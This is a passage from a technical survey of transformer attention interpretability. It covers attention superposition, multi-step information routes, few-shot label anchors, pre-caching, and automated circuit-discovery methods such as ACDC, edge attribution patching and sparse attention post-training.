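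In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence for this from an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature can move between positions using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

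He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went further and trained a replacement with its own queries and keys. Their method, Lorsa, gives each layer of Pythia-160M about 6,000 small heads instead of 12, of which only 64 are active at any position. Each small head reads a single number from every source and writes along a single direction $w_O$:

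$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output} = z_i\, w_O$$

They then calculated how much each original head contributed to each small one. For about half of the small heads, a single original head supplied at least 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two original heads, and the rest needed three or more. One small head that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7.

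In Llama-3.1-8B, small heads each handle part of an arithmetic problem. For "36+62=", three of them read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

Lorsa simplifies what a head copies more than where it attends. Groups of small heads share queries and keys of the original size, because smaller ones made the replacement much less accurate. He et al. also failed to find small heads that feed each other's queries or keys, the way previous-token heads feed induction heads. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine interpretable attention with a similar replacement for the MLPs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose the weight matrices instead. In the indirect-object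 circuit, they found a duplicate-name component in L3H0 and an induction component in L5H5 that both feed L8H6.

Whether real models use attention superposition is still in dispute. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that they do but say there is no confirmed example in a real language model. They want a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" example doesn't meet this standard, because L5H0 and L5H7 are both recognisable induction heads. Lorsa's design may also create some of the division. A head that copies any token writes in many directions, but Lorsa's units each write in only one direction, so Lorsa has to split the head across several units.

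### The same head across many texts

HeadVis shows a head's attention on a wide range of texts, together with the feature pairs behind any edge. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found an induction head that matches rhymes. At "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". An "-ea" sound at the end of a line matched the feature "line break after an 'ee' sound", and the head copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would.

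Another head had first attracted attention for helping to compute the width of a line of text. On ordinary data it did three unrelated things:

- It connected line breaks to earlier line breaks.
- It connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- It connected the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. This doesn't require superposition, because a head can write each result in a different direction. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the feature pairs for years suggested that it treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike.

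The "answer selection head" was named for its behaviour on multiple-choice prompts, but its role turned out to be broader. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. It was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues, where it attended to content the model had marked as relevant to what it was about to write. Different features were active in each setting, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues think this is a single general behaviour, though they examined only a handful of examples.

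A fourth head attends from a country's name to places outside that country. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head at the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream (an average cosine similarity of 0.17), but the head's query and key matrices turn them into partly opposed ones (−0.47). For cities elsewhere, the similarity between query and key is close to zero, so they receive more attention.

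On ordinary text, the head's behaviour was harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" (in "we've had a real laugh") with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair was "Ivory Coast" at the destination and "Zambian" at the source. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. The Zambian features were present at "a" because an earlier head at that position had read from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written them there.

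## Information that reaches the prediction through intermediate positions

In the passage about Zambia, the head at "Ivory" read features from "a" that an earlier head had brought there from "chikumbuso", so the information crossed two edges. In a *multi-step route* like this one, an intermediate position reads from the source in one layer, and the prediction position reads from the intermediate position in a later layer.

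Single knockouts can easily miss a route through an intermediate position. Suppose a model has two attention layers and three positions: a source S, an intermediate position M and the prediction position P. In layer 1, M copies a vector from S. In layer 2, P copies that vector from M, which raises the answer's logit by 2. P gives S almost no attention in either layer.

| Change | Gain in the answer's logit |
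|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Replace the token at S | 0 |
| Block S to P in both layers | 2 |
| Block S to M in layer 1 | 0 |
| Block M to P in layer 2 | 0 |
| Block S to M in layer 2 | 2 |
| Block M to P in layer 1 | 2 |

Blocking the direct edge from S to P has no effect, although the answer depends entirely on S. A pair of knockouts reveals the route, one blocking S to M in early layers and the other blocking M to P in later ones. The layers matter because when M reads from S in layer 2, it is too late for P to use the result. Even this pair doesn't prove that the same information crosses both edges, since M might contribute something of its own. To check, a researcher can change S in one run and let P read M's vector from that run, much as Gandikota and colleagues did with their relay heads.

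Testing every such route separately is impractical. In GPT-2 small, 144 edges lead directly from "Mary" to the final "to". Another 104,544 routes stop at exactly one position in between, since there are 11 such positions, 66 ways to choose two layers, and 12 heads to choose from in each layer. Most of the studies below therefore block or keep whole groups of edges between positions.

### What extra layers make possible

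*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tracks which input positions each position can access after each layer. At the start, each position can access only itself. When it reads from another position, it gains access to everything that position had already collected. If each position reads from one source per layer, the number of positions it can access at most doubles with each layer. A softmax head mixes all its sources, but *InfoFlow* counts only the source with the highest score, because recovering any other source from the mixture requires a very large network.

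They also prove that a two-layer model can efficiently find the smallest value of a simple function over all pairs of tokens. The first layer finds the partner that gives the smallest value for each token, and the second layer selects the smallest of these values at the last position. A single-layer model has to leave most of the comparisons to its MLP, and the number of parameters it needs for a given precision grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

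Information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so an earlier layer can't use information that first appears in a later layer. To complete "The company that owns Beats Music was founded by", a model might have to find "Apple" before it can look up the founder. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions with two such steps. When the model completed the first step too late, feeding the vector from that later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the failures.

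### Label words in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the question, such as film reviews that each end in "Sentiment: Positive" or "Sentiment: Negative". *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the label words serve as intermediate positions. In this account, early layers collect information about each example at its label, and later layers carry it to the prediction position.

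The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks, with one example per class. Setting the label words' attention to all earlier words to zero in the first five layers changed the models' outputs considerably. Doing the same in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen other words, made little difference. The evidence that information then moves from the labels to the prediction position comes from a correlation, not from blocking attention. In late layers, the amount of attention the prediction position gave each label distinguished the class the model chose from the others with a score of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

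A compression test provides better evidence for this later step. The researchers removed the examples and kept only the stored vectors at the label words and at formatting words such as "Sentiment:". They then counted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full prompt:

| What remains of the examples | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of labels and formatting | 79.5% | 89.1% |
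| Vectors of formatting and random other words | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, best of 20 random choices | 57.5% | 71.1% |
| Only the text of labels and formatting | 51.1% | 53.5% |

The difference between the first and last rows comes from what the label vectors had collected from the examples. But the best random choice did fairly well in GPT-J, so other positions may hold some of the same information. The label vectors also needed the formatting, because without it the model gave common words like "the" a higher probability than any label. GPT-2 XL answered only 51.9% of questions correctly with the full prompt, so reproducing the model's answers doesn't mean solving the task.

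### Contextualise, then aggregate

If each label collects information only from its own example, the model could process the examples independently. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether independent processing is enough for Gemma-2 2B to perform five tasks, such as giving a country's capital after examples like "France → Paris".

They kept a few edges and disabled all the others, rather than blocking only a few. To disable an edge from position A to position B, they replaced the keys and values that B received from A with those from a prompt where random words replaced the examples and the question. They did this in every layer and head, while other positions still received A's original keys and values.

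The simplest set of edges, which they call the parallel circuit, leads from each example's input to its output, and from all the outputs and the new question to the prediction position. They then added edges between the inputs or outputs of different examples. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With the added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | not needed |
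| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalisation | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

So examples exchange information before the prediction position reads from them. They exchange it mostly in the lower half of the layers, and the prediction position collects it mostly in the middle and upper layers. Bakalova and colleagues chose the added edges using these same accuracies, which could inflate the result, but the same sets of edges also preserved at least 90% of the accuracy with ten examples in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2.

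Replacing the edges' keys and values with those from other prompts helps show what the edges carry. The edges from the outputs to the prediction position seem to carry the task rather than particular words, because values from other valid examples worked just as well. Mismatched pairs such as "France → London" made the model fail in four of the tasks. In the sport task, the examples only had to pair some person with some sport. Replacing only the keys or only the queries had almost no effect, so these heads don't select examples that resemble the question, which induction heads would be expected to do. The edges between examples mainly carry the type of word to expect. In the capitals task, replacing their content hurt performance only when the new words weren't countries or cities.

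Exchanging information between examples matters more when the examples are ambiguous. English verbs like "put" have the same form in the present and the past, so they fit both the tense task and plain copying. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model still scored 95%, but the parallel circuit's score fell from 93% to 56%. A larger set of edges between examples, including some through the separators, raised its score to 90%.

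Bakalova and colleagues found that information moves from the ambiguous examples to the clear ones, rather than the reverse. They replaced what the prediction position reads from the clear examples with values from a prompt that contained only clear examples. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the new values came from valid examples of the right task. The same replacement for the ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy. The representations of the clear examples evidently have to include the information that other examples are ambiguous, which lets the clear examples outweigh the misleading ones.

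### Punctuation as a store

A full stop has little meaning of its own, but it is the first position that can attend to a whole sentence. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models store information at full stops. They trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. They then set residual-stream vectors to zero in one layer at a time, either at all full stops and question marks or at all other positions.

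Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. It was never both in Gemma, although it was sufficient but not necessary in three layers. Replacing the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt gave a similar ranking of the models. When the vector was replaced at layer 4, DeepSeek answered according to the other prompt in about 60% of cases, compared with about 20% for most other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was hardly any effect in Gemma.

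The results for GPT-2's late layers may arise simply because the example prompt ends in a question mark. If the model predicts from there, the question mark's vector must contain the answer by the last layer. The full stops are better evidence that intermediate positions store information. Keeping only their vectors was enough at layer 7, and from that layer on, keeping only the question mark's vector was enough, which suggests that the information moves from the full stops to the question mark at that layer.

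Zeroing nearly all vectors is also a drastic change. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when everything except the question mark was zeroed but badly when only the full stops were zeroed, even though the latter preserves more information. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. The differences between models may partly come from training, because the researchers updated all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method for the other two models.

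### Choosing an answer before choosing its letter

In a multiple-choice question, the model has to pick an option and then output its letter. The line break after the last option is the first position where the model can compare all of them. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the chosen option from the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The classifiers could read the choice at that line break in the middle layers, but at the words "Answer: (" they could read it only in later layers.

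The researchers tested whether these vectors encode the option or its letter by shuffling the letters, leaving the options in place, and not retraining the classifiers. At the line break, the classifiers still identified the position of the right option but no longer its letter. Near the answer, they identified the new letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to select an option first and attach the letter later.

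A classifier shows only that information is present, so Wong and colleagues also patched vectors along the classifiers' directions. They report that the results support the same two stages. Each patch changes a single direction, so the results could be affected by the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

### From an image to the answer

Models that process images usually place the image's tokens before the question. Visual information can then go directly to the answer or pass through the question's tokens.

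Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and blocked one of these routes at a time. They scored each description by how well its objects matched those in the original description. Even harmless knockouts scored only about 0.8. When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4, so the tokens of "describe the image" had stored a rough summary of it. When those tokens could not attend to the image but the generated words could, the score was zero, but the model also stopped producing meaningful text, so the knockout may have disrupted more than the flow of visual information. Finer details seem to pass directly from the image to the generated words, since words for an object attended strongly to its region of the image.

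*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) reports a longer chain for video. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on video and blocked attention edges in windows of nine layers. They found that frames exchange information in the early and middle layers, the question's tokens read from the frames, and the last token reads from the question in the middle and late layers. Blocking attention between frames in the first half of the layers lowered accuracy by 18.0 to 60.8 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell most on counting objects, where the example question has four options instead of two, so guessing is less likely to succeed. When the researchers kept only the routes they had identified, removing 58% of all attention edges, the model performed about as well as before.

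Harmful information can also reach the prediction through the question tokens. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added five irrelevant images to questions about a single image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, stopping the text tokens from attending to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the errors these images had caused and made 5% of the correct answers wrong. Blocking attention between images in the same layers corrected only 10% of the errors and made 57% of the correct answers wrong.

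The gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B do use the direct route, even though the model can usually answer without it.

The length of the response also affects whether its tokens need to read from the image directly. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) let the question's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-32B read from the image but blocked the answer's tokens from it. Accuracy fell when the model reasoned step by step before answering, but not when it answered immediately. This fits Kaduri and colleagues' result, since a description is also a long response.

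In the counting task, the loss was smaller when the block began later in the response. It was still about two thirds of its initial size when the block began after 32 generated tokens, but small when the block began after 64. By then the model has usually written the colours needed for the count, so its own text can serve as the intermediate store. Supplying the colours in the prompt removed the loss, but describing the same objects without their colours did not.

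### Do positions prepare information for later tokens?

The model also predicts the next token at each intermediate position. The information it stores there may be a by-product of that prediction, or the model may have learned to compute it for later positions to use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the first possibility *breadcrumbs* and the second *pre-caching*.

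Training encourages both. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the copy of the weights that the model uses at position $i$. The gradient that training follows is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction, while the second changes the computation at a position to improve predictions at later positions. *Myopic training* leaves out the second sum. The model can still read from earlier positions, but training doesn't adjust the computation there to help later predictions.

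Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires preparation. At some positions, a small transformer had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs. The model can easily compute the sine of each input as it arrives, but doing so doesn't help its prediction at that position. In one version of the task, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

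On ordinary text, myopic training did only slightly worse than ordinary training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 with ordinary training, compared with 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. However, these texts were only 64 tokens long, and in the Pythia models the gap between the two kinds of training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

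Some mechanisms do seem to require preparation. An induction head needs the label "the previous token was Aunt" at "Sally", even though that label doesn't help predict the word after "Sally". In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that two-layer models couldn't learn a task that depends on such labels when they were trained myopically.

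They also identified a third explanation, *circuit sharing*. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature it learns for positions where it helps will also appear at positions where it doesn't. So a feature that is useless for predicting the next token doesn't prove that the model is preparing for later ones. In a model trained on the board game Othello, both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to the representation of squares that had no bearing on the next legal move.

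Preparing for later tokens may make the current prediction worse. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) inserted an extra position after every token to make the prediction, so that the token's own position could specialise in storing information. This lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 at five model sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Part of the gain came from the extra computation, but a control with the same amount of computation and no separation still had a loss about 0.02 higher than the separated model at every size. The loss of Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 fell by a similar amount, 0.02, when a separate model supplied the earlier vectors and GPT-2 could specialise in the current token, though the two experiments differ in many ways.

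Predictions rely on distant storage positions. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026), limiting predictions to the nearest 64 storage positions raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.40 in models with separate positions for storage and prediction, and a similar limit raised it by 0.36 in an ordinary transformer. But *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) suggests that most of what a position computes beyond its own prediction is not for later use. If it were, keeping only the components behind the current prediction should have mainly harmed predictions of later tokens, but it did not.

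How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information the vectors before the final layer contain about later outputs. In models trained on text from an artificial grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find a path through a graph, where the right first step depends on the destination, the vectors also contained a good deal of information about much later steps.

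## Searching every connection at once

Researchers use knockouts and patches to test connections they already suspect matter, such as those from "Music" to "by". An automated search instead scores every connection in the model and keeps those that affect the prediction, which is difficult because there are so many connections to score.

Circuit searches treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLPs and the final logits. Besides attention edges, this graph contains *component edges*, which carry one component's output along the residual stream to the input of a later component at the same position. A head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, so each earlier component has three edges to it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 component edges in GPT-2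 small, with each edge counted once for all positions.

If we count every position separately, the 14-token sentence about Mary and John has about 450,000 component edges. Each of its 15,120 attention edges adds three connections, for the query, the key and the value, for a total of about 500,000. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 593,474 for such sentences in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. An exact search needs one forward pass per edge for each prompt, so searching GPT-2 small with the paper's 500 prompts would take nearly 300 million passes.

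### Greedy search

Conmy and colleagues made the search feasible by merging positions and discarding edges as they went. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Take one edge into the current component and replace what it carries with the vector from a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
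3. If the increase is below a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue with the next edge, and then with the components that still have an edge into the circuit.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested its search algorithm, ACDC, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

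ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. In two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, it did poorly when it patched in vectors from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges also changed the result. It still needs a patched run for every edge it tests.

### Estimating every edge from gradients

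One backward pass through the model computes the output's gradient, its sensitivity to small changes, at every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this to estimate the effects of all patches together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the idea to edges and call it *edge attribution patching*, or EAP. For an edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$, the score is

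$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the receiver's input, and $M$ is the measure of the output, such as the logit difference. If the sender's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient at the receiver is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the edges. Nanda estimates that the method is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

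Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already found by hand. EAP matched those circuits better on two of the tasks, but its scores were poor estimates of the exact effects. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patches and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Such errors are acceptable in a search if the important edges still rank near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

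### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the starting point. That rate is zero for some measures, such as the KL divergence from the clean model. This divergence is zero in the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient is zero there. EAP therefore can't use KL divergence, which is ACDC's usual measure.

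Saturation causes a subtler failure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, with a slope of 0.034, so a linear estimate made there misses nearly the whole effect.

Attention weights saturate in the same way. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.99 and a patched key lowers that edge's score by 6. The weight falls to 0.20, but the linear estimate predicts a fall to only 0.93, because the slope of the softmax at the original weight is 0.99 × 0.01. *AtP* (2024) corrects this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

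The estimates are also less reliable for large changes. In Nanda's tests on sentences like the one about Mary and John, they were good for the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads, but bad for whole residual-stream vectors and the first MLP. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because exact patching can rule out the false positives later.

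A variant called EAP-IG, for *integrated gradients*, reduces the problem of flat spots by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes these inputs from the middle of $T$ equal steps. With $e$ and $e'$ for the clean and corrupted input embeddings, the score becomes

$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{t-0.5}{T}(e - e')}$$

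In the flat-curve example, averaging the slope at five midpoints gives 0.953, close to the true 0.993. But in a transformer, which has many inputs, more steps don't make the score exact, because EAP-IG moves the whole prompt from corrupted to clean, while a real patch changes one edge. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes averaging as a way to mitigate saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that the result depends on the chosen path and its starting point.

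The scores also have to be turned into a circuit, and keeping the highest-scoring edges can leave fragments that don't connect the input to the output. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), EAP-IG circuits for a copying task recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy in four Pythia models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. But EAP-IG has the best average result on the MIB benchmark.

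*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) trains a mask over all edges together, with a penalty for each edge the mask keeps, instead of scoring edges separately. In CodeLlama-13B, this produced circuits that matched the model's performance on a reasoning task with 0.04% of the model's edges.

### Keeping positions apart

ACDC and EAP give each edge one score for the whole prompt, so they can't distinguish a head's work at the second "John" from its work at "to". Haklay and colleagues add attention edges to EAP and score every position separately. For a head with output $o_i$ at destination $i$, the score of an attention edge is

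$$(o_i' - o_i) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial o_i}$$

where $o_i'$ is the output after one change at source $j$. For a value edge, this is the output after a value patch:

$$o_i' = o_i + A_{ij}\, W_O\,(v_j' - v_j)$$

For a key or query edge, the change is in one attention score, here called $s_{ij}$:

$$\text{key: } s_{ij}' = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j'}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad \text{query: } s_{ij}' = \frac{q_i' \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

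The softmax then produces new weights for the whole row, and $o_i'$ is the head's output with those weights and the original values. An exact query patch changes the scores of all sources together. Haklay and colleagues instead use the new query only in the score for source $j$, which gives each source its own query edge. Since they recompute the head's output exactly and linearise only the rest of the model, saturation in that head's softmax doesn't distort the result.

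Here is a small example of what can go wrong when positions are merged. The numbers are invented scores for three component edges:

| Edge | "Mary" | Second "John" | "gave" | "to" | Sum | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | −2.8 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects, but they have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so A ranks last by its sum. Taking absolute values before summing fixes this, but it still ranks B above C, because B's weak effects at four positions add up to more than C's strong effect at one.

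To measure cancellation in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for sentences like the one about Mary and John twice, once summing the scores over positions before taking absolute values and once taking absolute values first. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two lists. Applying the same ranking method to different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. In the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%. To test for the problem seen with edge B, they compared summed absolute scores with each edge's largest score, and 17.5% of the top 1% differed, against 3.6% for the control. All these rankings use estimated scores, so they show that merging positions changes which edges a search selects, but they don't measure the edges' exact effects.

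To build a connected circuit, Haklay and colleagues start from the logits at the prediction position and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit. They then remove any component that no path connects to the input. On prompts about later years, the resulting circuits matched the model about as well as circuits that don't distinguish positions, and had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is by definition, because a circuit that doesn't distinguish positions must include an edge at every position or at none.

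Prompts of different lengths need an extra step, since the fifth token of one prompt may not correspond to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose and apply the labels. When Claude was also shown which tokens the output was most sensitive to, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on labels chosen by people. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate searches.

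### Routes from a single run

Ferrando and Voita need neither gradients nor a corrupted prompt. They work backwards from the final vector at the prediction position, splitting each vector $y$ into the terms that sum to it and keeping the terms closest to the total. The proximity of a term $z$ is

$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\left(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose $y$ = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 0). The proximities are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the two terms get shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The search keeps edges whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and repeats the calculation at the vectors they come from. The edges that remain are the *information flow routes*.

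For sentences like the one about Mary and John, this takes about 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes Ferrando and Voita cite for ACDC. In GPT-2 small, the routes consisted mostly of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but they also included several heads outside that circuit that were active in almost every prompt. These extra heads matter just as much in sentences with three different names, so they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for those sentences. The previous-token heads, which are part of the circuit, were also important in both kinds of sentence.

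The choice of comparison prompt can also hide relevant heads. In the task about years, replacing the starting year with one that ends in "01" hardly changed which heads were active, because the model still has to find a larger number. With "00", the heads thought to compare the years became less important. Ferrando and Voita regard this as a weakness of patching, but their own method also depends on the choice of prompts whenever it compares two kinds. Without a comparison, it finds what shapes the vectors that lead to the prediction, which may be unrelated to choosing "Mary" over "John".

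Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, use an even simpler score and then test the selected edges by knockout. They multiply each edge's attention weight by the length of the source's value vector, leaving out the start marker and edges from a position to itself. Starting at the prediction position, they keep the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, move to the positions those edges come from, and repeat this for four steps. They then block all the selected edges and compare the damage with that from ten random sets of the same size. Each row covers 100 prompts:

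| Task | Model | Average number of edges | Drop, selected edges | Drop, random edges | Prompts where random edges did at least as much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
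| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

The drops for induction are in the answer's logit, and those for the indirect object are in the logit difference. Selecting the edges takes one forward pass, while patching each head of GPT-2 small once takes 145.

The random sets are a weak control, as Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge, because they contain far less attention weight. Most edges have weights close to zero, and blocking them hardly changes a head's output, so any method that tends to select edges with large weights would beat random edges. A control with the same total attention weight would show how much of the 4.42 comes from choosing the right edges, but Manvi and Tajreen didn't run one.

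The selected edges also form an incomplete circuit. On the induction task, they nearly always included L4H11, L5H5 and L5H8, which are known previous-token and induction heads, but only sometimes included the known heads in later layers. Ranking edges by attention weight alone worked almost as well.

### Training a model to use fewer edges

Another way to simplify the search is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every attention edge in existing models and continues training them. The query and key determine the probability that a gate is open, and a closed gate sets the edge's weight to exactly zero after the softmax. The remaining weights aren't rescaled, so a head can copy nothing without needing a sink. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss at or below a target. If the loss rises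 above the target, the penalty on open gates automatically weakens.

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Active attention edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. In the sparse GPT-2, each head averages far less than one active edge per destination.

Circuits in the sparse models were much smaller. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Across the other tasks in both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Features were also easier to trace. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on "small", compared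 with more than forty in the original. Computing an attribution graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed edges contribute exactly zero.

These results show that a transformer can predict text almost as well with very few edges. They don't show that the original model relies on the same edges, because training changed the weights. The sparse model has a similar loss and was also trained to imitate the original's outputs, but two models can make similar predictions on average through different computations. For "large" and "small", at least, the sparse GPT-2 resembles an ordinary model in that "opposite" and "large" features drive the keys of the heads that produce the answer, much as Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

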